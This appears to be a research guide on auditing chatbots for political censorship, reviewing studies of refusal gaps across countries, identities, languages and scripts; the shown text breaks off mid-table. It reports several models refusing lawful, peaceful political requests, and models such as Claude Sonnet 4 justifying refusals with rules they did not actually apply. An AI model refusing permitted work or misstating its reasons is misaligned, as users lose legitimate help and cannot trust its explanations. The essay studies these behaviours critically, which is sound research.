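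All seven models refused the neutral questions less often than the explicit prompts. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 32.5% to 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-70B's fell only from 25.8% to 11.8%, so it still refused harmless questions at nearly half its original rate. The topic itself seems to explain a good part of its refusals.

The highest rate on the neutral questions, 26.7% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, is much weaker evidence. About 87% of that model's replies were failures, such as irrelevant text or a repeat of the question, and the rate excludes them. Refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies. Yadav and colleagues still describe both this model and DeepSeek's as actively censoring.

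Their definition can also overcount or undercount suppression. They count "I don't know" as a complete refusal, so a model that simply lacks the information can be counted as censoring. A model can also say it would be happy to answer questions about Tiananmen, then refuse the first one. A low refusal rate on the neutral questions therefore doesn't rule out suppression, and an auditor would also need to ask actual questions about the topic.

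The country versions don't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the wording either, because a language model wrote a new prompt for each country. The models refused most often in Chinese and Russian contexts and least often in American and French ones, but differences in wording could explain some of that gap.

### The Oversight Board study

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a large substitution test with fixed wording. The Board independently reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta funds the Board through a trust and made one of the tested models, but the Board states that Meta had no part in the research.

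In March 2026, the researchers queried ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each jurisdiction had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

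Each model received seven English prompts about each target, five times each. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing violence. The queries came from an address in Australia, outside all ten jurisdictions, and went through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the adjustable safety filters off. Excluding technical failures left 13,524 answers. People and automated classifiers sorted them into refusals and fulfilled requests, and the classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

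For the flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
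| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On the opinion prompts, there was no significant gap in refusals between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions, at 41% for both. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often for permissive jurisdictions, however, and Gemini 3 Pro more often for restrictive ones. The models refused nearly all requests involving violence, 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. The large gap appeared only when the user wanted critical material, so an audit that asked only for opinions would have missed it.

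Some models justified refusals with policies that they did not apply to everyone. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's President Erdoğan, once on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three out of five flyers about Xi Jinping on the grounds that it didn't produce content attacking world leaders, but it too wrote every flyer about Trump and Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not a reliable explanation. Substituting one leader for another can still show that an account is wrong, because a rule against criticising any leader would have blocked the flyers about Trump as well.

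Thousands of answers can add little evidence when they share the same few prompts and countries. The two requests for critical material produced at most 4,000 answers. If those were independent, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The Board instead used a statistical model that allows for similarities among answers that share a jurisdiction, target or AI model. It estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. This is good evidence of a gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

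The Board acknowledges that it used few prompts. It had one wording for the flyer and one for the limerick, so it did substitution testing but hardly any paraphrase testing. A differently worded request for a flyer could have produced a different gap. The Board also told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have made them more compliant than they are in ordinary use.

The Board also did not find out why the gap exists. It lists bias in the training data, the effects of later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, alone or together. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the study, adds in the summary *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated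 Press asked several AI companies about the findings and received no immediate reply.

### Does a new name also change the risk?

Replacing King Charles with the king of Thailand also changes the legal risk, because Thailand punishes insults to its king and a person who hands out the flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. A model that refuses in order to protect the user will produce the same gap as a model that refuses in order to protect the monarchy. The Australian address does not rule out the first explanation, since an API normally doesn't pass the user's location to the model and the Board's prompt described a protest in Thailand.

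Some of the Board's own results suggest that the models take risk into account. Of the 232 responses saying there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. But Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation. People there can mock their president freely, yet Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions for critical material, above at least one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of those requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. It may be reacting to the dispute with China, or to contested subjects more generally.

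Changing the name in a prompt can also change how much of the model's training data is relevant. That data probably includes far more about Britain's House of Lords than about Cambodia's parliament, and the model might decline a question about Cambodia's parliament because it has too little information.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) controls for both objections. It uses 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 subjects, such as pension reform and voter identification. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, which differ only in the cities and the name of the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI, offered a practical plan for a petition in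 a Canadian city, but in the Chinese version it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels.

The fictional places are a good control for knowledge because no model has read anything about pension reform in the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate. The Chinese models refused requests about these places only slightly more often than requests about real democracies, so lack of knowledge can explain little of the gap of about 60 points. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly recognised 95.2% of the requests that voiced criticism without organising anyone, so they evidently understood what the user wanted.

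An auditor can control for risk by making the task itself safer. In half of Liu and colleagues' requests, the user wanted to organise other people, for example in a strike or a boycott, and in the other half the user wanted only to research and write something alone. Half of each kind supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Writing alone in support of the government should be about the safest political activity in China. Liu and colleagues don't give a separate refusal rate for those requests when set in China, but the Chinese models refused 86.1% of all the requests set there. Even if they refused every request of the other three kinds, they must have refused at least 44% of the safest kind. Concern for the user's safety is a poor explanation for refusing so many of these requests.

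Concern for the user's safety is a better explanation for the American models' refusals in the same experiment. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a democracy. Across all three settings, they refused only 0.5% of the solitary tasks, so nearly all their refusals concerned organising people, where the danger to the user is real.

Apolitical requests test whether the models avoid helping people organise whatever the topic. Liu and colleagues included 12, including one for a charity book drive in Guangzhou and Wuhan. Asking for help organising others raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 8 percentage points on the apolitical requests and by 27 on the political ones. However, the 8-point rise amounts to only about two answers out of 24.

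All the real foreign cities in the experiment were in democracies, so China was the only real country tested where organising a protest is especially dangerous. Adding Iran or Belarus would provide a useful control. If the Chinese models refused requests about Tehran and Minsk as often as requests about Beijing, general caution about repressive countries would be the better explanation. If they helped with Tehran and Minsk but not with Beijing, danger to the user could not explain the difference. An auditor could also state that the user lives in Brisbane and will use the flyer there, although models may treat users differently depending on what they say about themselves. The language of the prompts also matters, because the gap between China and the democracies was much smaller when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese.

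## Does the answer depend on who asks and from where?

A person in Bangkok and a person in London might ask a chatbot for the same flyer about Thailand's king and get different results. The Oversight Board's study could not have detected this, because all its queries came from one address in Australia. To detect it, an auditor needs sock puppets, simulated users whose account, history, location or stated identity the auditor controls. If two groups of puppets ask the same questions and differ only in location, for example, then location is the likely cause of any consistent difference in their answers.

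### From landlords to chatbots

The method comes from tests for racial discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development audited landlords. Other researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names that signaled the applicant's race, such as Emily and Lakisha. They assigned the names at random, so the two groups of employers were alike on average and the name could explain a difference in replies.

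Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing online platforms in the same way. They begin with SABRE, a booking system American Airlines ran for travel agents, which listed many airlines' flights. The company arranged the results to favour its own flights, and its president told Congress that this was why it had the system. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking rules to anyone who asked. Chatbot companies rarely publish anything so specific, so outsiders have to rely on testing.

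Sock puppets are one of five kinds of audit that Sandvig and colleagues describe, according to teaching slides by Penn HCI. The others are reading the code, studying users without interfering, scraping (collecting results automatically) and crowdsourcing the test to real people.

Housing audits sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and the result for any one landlord hardly mattered. A chatbot audit tests one company repeatedly, and if it uses only one account per group, an oddity of that account can look like the company's policy.

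The older audits that sent people instead of letters also had a problem, because two human testers always differ in more than race. Two accounts can differ in unintended ways too, such as their age or the reputation of their internet address. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes how to build and verify a puppet's profile. For a chatbot with a memory feature, the auditor could check the list of saved facts. If the service never registered that a puppet was supposed to be a student, the auditor can't learn how it treats students from identical answers.

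### What an auditor can vary

| Feature | How to vary it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | Add a sentence about the user | Length and wording of the prompt |
| Conversation history | Put other messages before the test question | The chatbot's earlier replies |
| Stored memory | Let the service save facts, then open a new chat | Which facts it saved, and how it worded them |
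| Account age | Compare old and new accounts | Past use, security checks |
| Paid tier | Compare free and paying accounts | The model itself |
| Network location | Connect from different countries | Available models, app language |
| App or API | Send the same question to both | System prompt, filters, web search |

The user's stated identity is the easiest feature to test. An auditor might ask the same question in two prompts, one beginning "I am a journalist in Ankara" and the other "I am a dentist in Ankara". A third prompt should begin with something irrelevant, such as "I have a brown dog", because any extra sentence can alter an answer.

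Conversation history is easier to control through an API, where the auditor can usually supply the whole earlier exchange, including the chatbot's replies, so that every test starts from the same text. In an app, the chatbot writes its own replies, so two histories diverge after the first message even if the sock-puppet accounts type the same words.

Paying customers often get a better model, so their answers may be better on every subject. Auditors can account for this by comparing the gap between control and suspected topics in each tier. Suppose free accounts get complete answers to 60% of control questions and 40% of questions on the suspected topic, while paid accounts get 85% and 65%. The free service is worse, but the gap is 20 points in both tiers, so there is no sign that the free tier suppresses the suspected topic more.

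### Designing the test

A sound test of location, or of any other feature in the table, has six steps:

1. Fix the questions in advance, with control topics among them, and send every puppet exactly the same text.
2. Set up several accounts for each condition and let a random draw decide which account gets which condition. If the first ten accounts all became Turkish and the next ten German, anything that changed during registration would look like an effect of location.
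3. Open a fresh session for each question and switch off memory, unless memory is the feature under test. Otherwise one refusal may make the next more likely.
4. Send each question from all the conditions at the same time. Otherwise, a test that queries Germany on Monday and Turkey on Tuesday could mistake an overnight change to a filter or system prompt for a difference between countries.
5. Include pairs of identical puppets, with the same location and settings. Their answers will still differ somewhat, and that difference is the background noise.
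6. Remove anything that reveals the condition before people or a judge model score the answers. Sandvig and colleagues note that auditors who send human testers can't do this, which exposes them to the charge that they produced the discrimination they expected.

Which puppet gets refused can show an effect of location even when the number of disagreements doesn't. Suppose a puppet in Berlin and one in Istanbul ask the same 100 questions, and on 15 of them one gets a refusal and the other an answer. Two identical Berlin puppets also disagree on 15, so that much disagreement could be noise. But noise should split the refusals about evenly between the two puppets. If the Istanbul puppet got the refusal in 13 of the 15 cases, noise is a poor explanation, since 15 coin tosses come out at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time.

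Even that result might be peculiar to one account. Companies often test changes on a fraction of their users, and the Istanbul account may have been part of such a test. Ruling this out requires a fair number of accounts. If a question drew refusals on 2 of 20 Berlin accounts and 8 of 20 Istanbul accounts, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in 15 even if location made no difference.

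### Twelve countries, thirteen languages

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues ran the broadest test of location for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models, testing seven only online, seven only on their own servers, and DeepSeek V3 both ways. They queried the online models from 12 countries through VPNs, which route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, and checked the locations against a database because VPN companies sometimes misreport them.

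The 1,118 queries are statements and questions that the researchers considered controversial or taboo: 550 on politics, 228 on religion, 120 on sexuality, 114 containing hate speech and 106 that are unsafe in general, such as how to build a bomb. Many appear in only one country's set, while others are shared between countries. The researchers wrote the queries in English and used software to translate them into 13 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Twelve native speakers checked the translations. To save money, the researchers sent at most 20 queries per country and category.

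They sort the replies into hard moderation, meaning a refusal, and soft moderation, which includes evasions, heavy disclaimers and falsehoods. Soft moderation is broader than soft suppression. When the researchers sent Gemini the statement that gay people are a burden to society, it replied that it strongly disagreed. They counted this as soft moderation, although the user got a direct response and missed no facts. The rates for hate speech (53%) and generally unsafe content (70%) are therefore poor measures of withheld information. The rates for politics (17%) and religion (13%) are more relevant, though disagreement can inflate them too.

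A custom classifier found soft moderation in 54% of the replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT, acting as judges, each found about 16%. The researchers combined the three verdicts. They had trained the classifier largely on replies to provocative prompts as examples of moderation and replies to harmless prompts as examples of its absence, so it may partly be detecting sensitive topics rather than moderation. But topic can't explain all of its results, because it flagged only 13% of the replies from WizardLM, an uncensored model given the same kinds of queries.

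#### How much did location matter?

Replies to queries from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. The mix of models is a simpler explanation than the regulatory, cultural or infrastructural reasons Lipphardt and colleagues suggest. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 answered queries from Russia, because OpenAI and Google did not serve the country. Claude had the highest overall moderation rate (38.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the lowest (20.6%). Claude was one of three services in the Russian average but one of eight in the American one, so the Russian figure could be higher even if no service treated Russians differently. Political moderation was also 15% below average in Russia, which does not fit well with the theory that companies were deferring to the Russian government.

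Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the German political queries over 50% of the time when they were sent from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. Lipphardt and colleagues report that the difference between India and Brazil is highly significant.

But that test may overstate the certainty. Each location contributed about 20 queries about German politics in up to 13 languages, or some 260 replies. Replies to translations of the same query are probably similar. If their correlation were 0.6, the 260 replies would provide only as much information as about 32 independent ones, and a 21-point gap between two such groups could be due to chance. Matching the same queries across countries would recover some precision, but only half of the 20 were certain to be the same everywhere, because the researchers drew the other half at random.

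An API normally doesn't tell the model where the user is, so a real effect of location would have to come from something like a regional filter or different servers. Lipphardt and colleagues wrote the location into the prompt for one model, Qwen 2.5, which they ran on their own machines, and found no significant change in moderation.

The study's best-established finding about location is that some services block entire countries. Of the eight online services, three answered from China, three from Russia, and only DeepSeek from Cuba and Iran. The others returned a message that they did not serve the country. This restriction is severe, but it applies to every topic.

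#### Separating location from language and corpus

In principle, the design separates the effects of corpus, language and location well. Lipphardt and colleagues sent queries from every country's corpus, in every language, from every location where the service worked. They could therefore send a German political query in Zulu from Brazil, so an effect of the Zulu language would not be mistaken for an effect of being in South Africa. A study that used only the local language in each country could not have separated those two effects.

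The paper's summary again blurs the distinction between location and language. It reports differences of up to 60% "across locations", but the rates it gives as an example, soft moderation of 14.3% in German and 24.9% in Zulu, are for languages. Overall moderation ranged from 22.4% in Portuguese to 33.8% in Zulu, a much wider gap than the three points by which Russia exceeded the average location.

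The corpora are not matched either. The shared queries had the highest moderation rate, about 56%, but they include 105 of the 106 generally unsafe queries and no political ones, so models would moderate them heavily regardless of their cultural context. The high rate is therefore weak evidence for the suggestion by Lipphardt and colleagues that models are more conservative when a problematic statement has no clear cultural context.

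Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat queries, and they collected data over about three months. They describe neither simultaneous queries nor identical control pairs, so there is no direct measure of the noise between locations. Because they published the replies, other researchers could remove the differences in models and questions by analyzing only the fixed half of the queries from the eight countries where all eight online services worked, but that analysis would still lack repeated queries.

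#### Shorter and faster replies

Moderated replies had a median length of 398 characters and took a median of 3.29 seconds, compared with 906 characters and 6.00 seconds for other replies. Lipphardt and colleagues take this as a sign that services filter some queries before the model writes a full answer.

The difference in length is enough to explain the difference in time. A service that needs 1.2 seconds to start and then writes about 190 characters a second, whatever the subject, would produce both medians. Pooling the services also makes moderated replies look faster, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most, took 4.4 seconds on average, while DeepSeek took 24.6. An auditor looking for an early filter should compare replies of equal length from one service.

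#### DeepSeek on the researchers' servers and through its API

DeepSeek V3 soft-moderated 26.8% of queries through the company's API and 23.2% on the researchers' own servers. The paper's abstract and conclusion wrongly reverse this comparison, but the detailed results and the list of claims for replication both put the API rate higher. Outright refusals were slightly less common through the API, at 3.5% compared with 4%.

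A gap of 3.6 points could come from different default settings. The gap on Chinese religious queries was much larger, with 41.4% through the API and about 24% locally. This is better evidence that the hosted service adds something on particular subjects, perhaps a hidden instruction or a filter. Lipphardt and colleagues tested no apps, so their results don't show what users of DeepSeek's app get.

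### Playing a role is different from being the user

In many experiments on identity, the model plays a persona. *No for Some, Yes for Others* covers 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and 16 models with downloadable weights. The model has to classify a text as, for example, "a Muslim person" would, and the prompt doesn't identify the user as Muslim.

The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When models were asked to rate how offensive a text was, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B. The average refusal rate across models was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for logical inference. Rates varied less between personas, from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person.

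White personas had the second-highest rate, 12.3%, which would be surprising if the models were singling out a minority. The result fits better with caution about guessing how members of any race think. That caution is reasonable, and it is not evidence that a model would refuse to help a Black user.

A persona can still greatly affect how often a particular model refuses. Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than their predecessors, while Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified refusals by their opening words, including "No,", which could also be an answer to prompts that asked whether a persona *would* classify a text in a certain way.

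Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned 162 personas to seven models and compared them with 30 versions of "a helpful assistant". The versions mean the same thing, so any variation among them comes from wording and provides a good noise baseline, much like the variation between identical sock puppets. The 162 personas produced more variation than this baseline in every test. But refusal rates also differed sharply between personas with equivalent meanings. An auditor who describes each identity in only one way may therefore mistake the effect of a word, such as "homosexual" rather than "gay", for the effect of the identity.

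Their largest difference also shows why giving the model a role is a poor substitute for changing who the user is. On questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.6 points lower when it played a person with a fascist ideology than when it played an asexual person. A model that plays a fascist may give false answers to stay in character. Testing whether it would also give them to a user who said he was a fascist requires a prompt in the user's own voice.

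### AI agents as sock puppets

An auditor can state an identity in one sentence, but building up weeks of believable activity takes much more work. Older sock puppet accounts followed scripts and behaved rather predictably. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting from the US election of November 2024. Before each action, the model read a post and decided, in the role of the account's persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

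The researchers created 14 personas by combining census demographics with political types from survey research. Each persona had 80 accounts, run by agents with identical instructions and randomly divided into four groups of 20. One group was the baseline, and each of the others changed one signal visible to X: the birth date, a display name suggesting another gender, or the location of the internet address. Because the agents' instructions were the same, if X showed the "older" accounts different posts, it was responding to the birth date and not to older people's habits. Studies of real users can't easily separate the two.

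Changing these signals had little average effect across all personas. Two of 18 estimates were significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects pointed in different directions. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's algorithm responds to demographic signals, but differently for different people, so the effects cancel out in the average. They call this analysis exploratory, and 20 accounts per group are too few to show reliably which personas were affected.

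To test whether a chatbot's answers depend on who asks, an auditor could have agents with fixed personas chat about work, health or politics for some weeks and then all ask the same test questions in a new session. The agents should not write the test questions themselves, because an agent playing a dissident would phrase them differently from one playing a dentist. The agents' earlier messages would also depend on the chatbot's replies, so their chat histories would diverge. An auditor comparing locations would have to treat that divergence as part of the effect or use one fixed history for all agents.

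### Realism, legal risk and donated chats

Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no lived experience and may misjudge what a given person would do. They argue that to compare two groups with the same persona, the agents need only behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. However, their accounts were all new, and a platform may give more weight to a stated age when it has little other data about a user. New accounts also risk suspension, so the researchers staggered registration, added human-like delays and matched internet addresses to locations. A service that detects an auditor could also change its answers instead of suspending the account.

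Deception raises ethical questions too. Sandvig and colleagues point out that discrimination audits waste people's time without their consent, which only an important question can justify. They contrast these audits with a 2001 study of customer service, in which a Columbia professor sent restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and the university. A chatbot audit imposes less on people because software reads the messages. Lipphardt and colleagues also limited how fast they sent queries and, where they could, opted out of having them used for training.

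Terms of service may forbid false registration details, multiple accounts, automated use of the app or getting round a regional block. Morosini and colleagues, who worked with a law clinic, read the US ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* as permission for researchers to break a platform's terms. That reading is generous, because the case concerned criminal liability under a US computer-crime law. A company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws. It is safer to avoid false accounts where the research question allows it, for instance by stating the asker's identity in a prompt sent through an ordinary API account.

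Auditors can also ask users to donate their chat histories. These come from real accounts with their own memories, paid tiers and locations, so auditors don't need to invent personas. But users ask different questions, so auditors can seldom check whether a question refused for one person was answered for another. People who have noticed refusals may also be more willing to donate, which would make refusals look more common than they are. The histories can also contain medical or family secrets, including those of people who never agreed to take part.

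Volunteers could instead put the same few questions to the chatbot from their own accounts, at an agreed time, and send in only those answers. That gives matched prompts and exposes much less private material. The auditor still can't assign anyone an age or a country at random, so if older volunteers got more refusals, the reason might be their past conversations rather than their age. To find out which, the auditor could then compare sock puppets that share one history and differ only in stated age.

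## What does asking in another language reveal?

An API normally doesn't pass the user's location to the model, but the language of the prompt is always part of the model's input. Changing the language can therefore change an answer even when changing the location does not. It can also help an auditor distinguish an inherited bias from a rule about a topic, because the two should affect different languages.

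Suppose a chatbot answers questions about the Tiananmen crackdown fully in English but evasively in Chinese. Bias inherited from the training data would explain this well, since Chinese censors had little power over English text. If the chatbot is just as evasive in English and Portuguese, the developer more likely trained it to avoid the subject or added a filter that recognises the subject in any language. Few people writing in Portuguese were ever subject to Chinese censorship, so the training data is a less likely cause.

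### Where this reasoning fails

A filter may contain words from only one language. If it blocks Liu Xiaobo's name in Simplified characters, it will miss the name in Latin letters and in Traditional characters, where two of the three characters are different. An inherited bias might also affect only one script. To test for a filter, the auditor can put the Simplified characters into an otherwise English question. If the service returns an instant error, but answers the same question with the name in Latin letters, the characters are the likely trigger.

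Safety training can also be uneven across languages. If a developer does most of it in English, the model may refuse a request in English but fulfil it in a language that the training hardly covered. The reverse can happen too. Lipphardt and colleagues found more moderation in Zulu than in German.

Models' answers are also less informed and worse written in languages with little text online. A vague answer in Turkmen about Turkmenistan's president could come from censored sources or from a capability gap that makes the model vague about everything in Turkmen.

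### One language in two scripts

Comparing languages usually requires translation, and a flawed translation can change the answer. Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing two scripts for written Chinese. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. "Tell me about Taiwan" has the same words in the same order in both scripts. But computers store the characters that differ under different codes, so a model can tell the scripts apart and may associate each with the text it was trained on in that script.

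Comparing answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese still has flaws. One Simplified character can correspond to several Traditional ones, so automatic conversion sometimes picks the wrong character. Chinese speakers abroad use both scripts, and the amount of training text in each probably differs.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They left out Chinese models, whose developers may have added explicit restrictions. They asked each model to "Tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects: 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists, 500 political prisoners and 65 subjects they chose by hand. As controls, they used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They sent each prompt to each model ten times.

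In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs covered farming, dance and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. Its Traditional Chinese answer described camps, surveillance and genocide.

#### How the classifier works

Ahmed and colleagues scored thousands of such answers with the classifier they had trained on Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia, holding back a fifth of the articles for testing. This fine-tuned language model scores each text from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored), and anything above 0.5 counts as censored. The researchers converted answers in Traditional characters to Simplified before scoring them, so that the script itself could not affect the scores.

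The classifier labelled 99.98% of the held-out encyclopedia articles correctly, compared with 91% of the news articles from state media and the New York Times. The drop suggests it had partly learned to tell two encyclopedias apart. Still, 91% on an unfamiliar kind of text is good evidence that it also detects something censored sources share.

The researchers also counted refusals, scored how opinionated the answers were by adding a positive and a negative sentiment score, and measured how closely the answers associated each subject with positive and negative adjectives. They expected answers in Simplified Chinese to be less opinionated, because censorship discourages people from writing opinions.

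#### Separating the prompt from the answer

A model normally answers a Chinese question in Chinese, so a gap between the scripts could come from the language of the question or of the answer. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also asked in English and told the model to answer in one script or the other. Any gap that remains should come from the language of the answer.

The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant gap between the scripts, according to the study's p-values.

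| Measure | Chinese prompt, sensitive subjects | Chinese prompt, random nouns | English prompt, sensitive subjects | English prompt, random nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opinionated wording | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Classifier | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Links to adjectives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show censorship bias and that it probably depends on the language of both the prompt and the answer. With Chinese prompts, 17 gaps are significant on sensitive subjects and 8 on random nouns, which gives some support to the idea of censorship bias. With English prompts, the counts are 15 and 13. Censorship can hardly explain a gap on random nouns, so these results are weak evidence that writing the answer in Simplified characters introduces censorship bias. Comparing the sizes of the gaps directly would be a better test than counting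 the significant ones.

Refusals are the least convincing measure, because the researchers counted a difference in either direction as potential evidence. Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified, and refusals totaled 9,835 in Traditional and 7,850 in Simplified. Uneven safety training is a more plausible explanation than mainland censorship for extra refusals in the script used in Taiwan, especially since sexual subjects drew the most refusals.

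The classifier gives clearer results. When asked in Chinese, GPT-4o and both Gemini models produced more censored-sounding text in Simplified than in Traditional on sensitive subjects, but not on nouns. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost none of the Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. The theory doesn't predict this reversal, and the study doesn't explain it.

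A model's weak language skills can look like evasion. When Meta's Llama 3.2 was told in English to answer in Traditional Chinese, it failed to do so 975 times, compared with 22 times for Simplified. Many of the failures were Chinese answers spelled out in Latin letters. An auditor who counted these failures as deflections would have found a large gap between the two scripts that had nothing to do with politics.

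Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause without knowing the training data. But they found that Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use, includes pages from 325 of 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls.

### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the inherited route more directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). Their six studies trace state media from the training data to the models' answers.

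The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Developers of commercial models could have removed such documents, so the researchers gave those models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.

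In the third study, an experiment, the researchers continued training Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model with downloadable weights, on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original when asked in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more strongly. The experiment therefore shows that state media can cause the skew, but not how much of the skew in commercial models comes from state media.

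The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This weakens the simple version of the language test, because a model could learn a skew from Chinese text and show a milder form of it in Japanese or even English. A skew in several languages therefore does not prove that someone wrote a rule.

Two further studies compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine people, not knowing which answer was which, rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports rates for individual models from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

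The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In such a country, one government's control of the media can shape most of what people write in the language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language. A general tendency to favour every government in its own language would not explain this pattern, because it would have produced the same gap in free countries.

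Waight and colleagues call this last result correlational. Countries without a free press may also have less text online, and a model trained on little besides official text may repeat its phrases. The pattern does seem to last, since Good Authority reports that it held for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

Together, the six studies are strong evidence that censorship can skew a model without any decision by its developer. But they mostly measure how favourable an answer is rather than which facts it leaves out.

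### Prompt language against model origin

If censored text were the whole explanation, Chinese and American models' answers should change by similar amounts when the user switches languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) provides data for checking this. The study drew 60 political issues from 13,374 news articles, 30 about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. Combining these with 100 writing requests (such as a letter to the user's boss), three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models. An automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal or rated it on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

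Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of answers differ in their mix of labels and is 0 when the mixes are identical. Switching between English and Chinese gave an average of 0.0663, and switching between American and Chinese models gave 0.0559. Language mattered more on many issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while origin mattered more on many issues about the United States, such as its influence in Latin America. The averages differ only slightly, and Lim and Röttger note that they can't separate a model's origin from its training data.

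The published percentages are better evidence about causes than the averages are. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of wholly positive answers rose when the prompt changed from English to Chinese.

| Model | Issues about the US | Issues about China | Difference |
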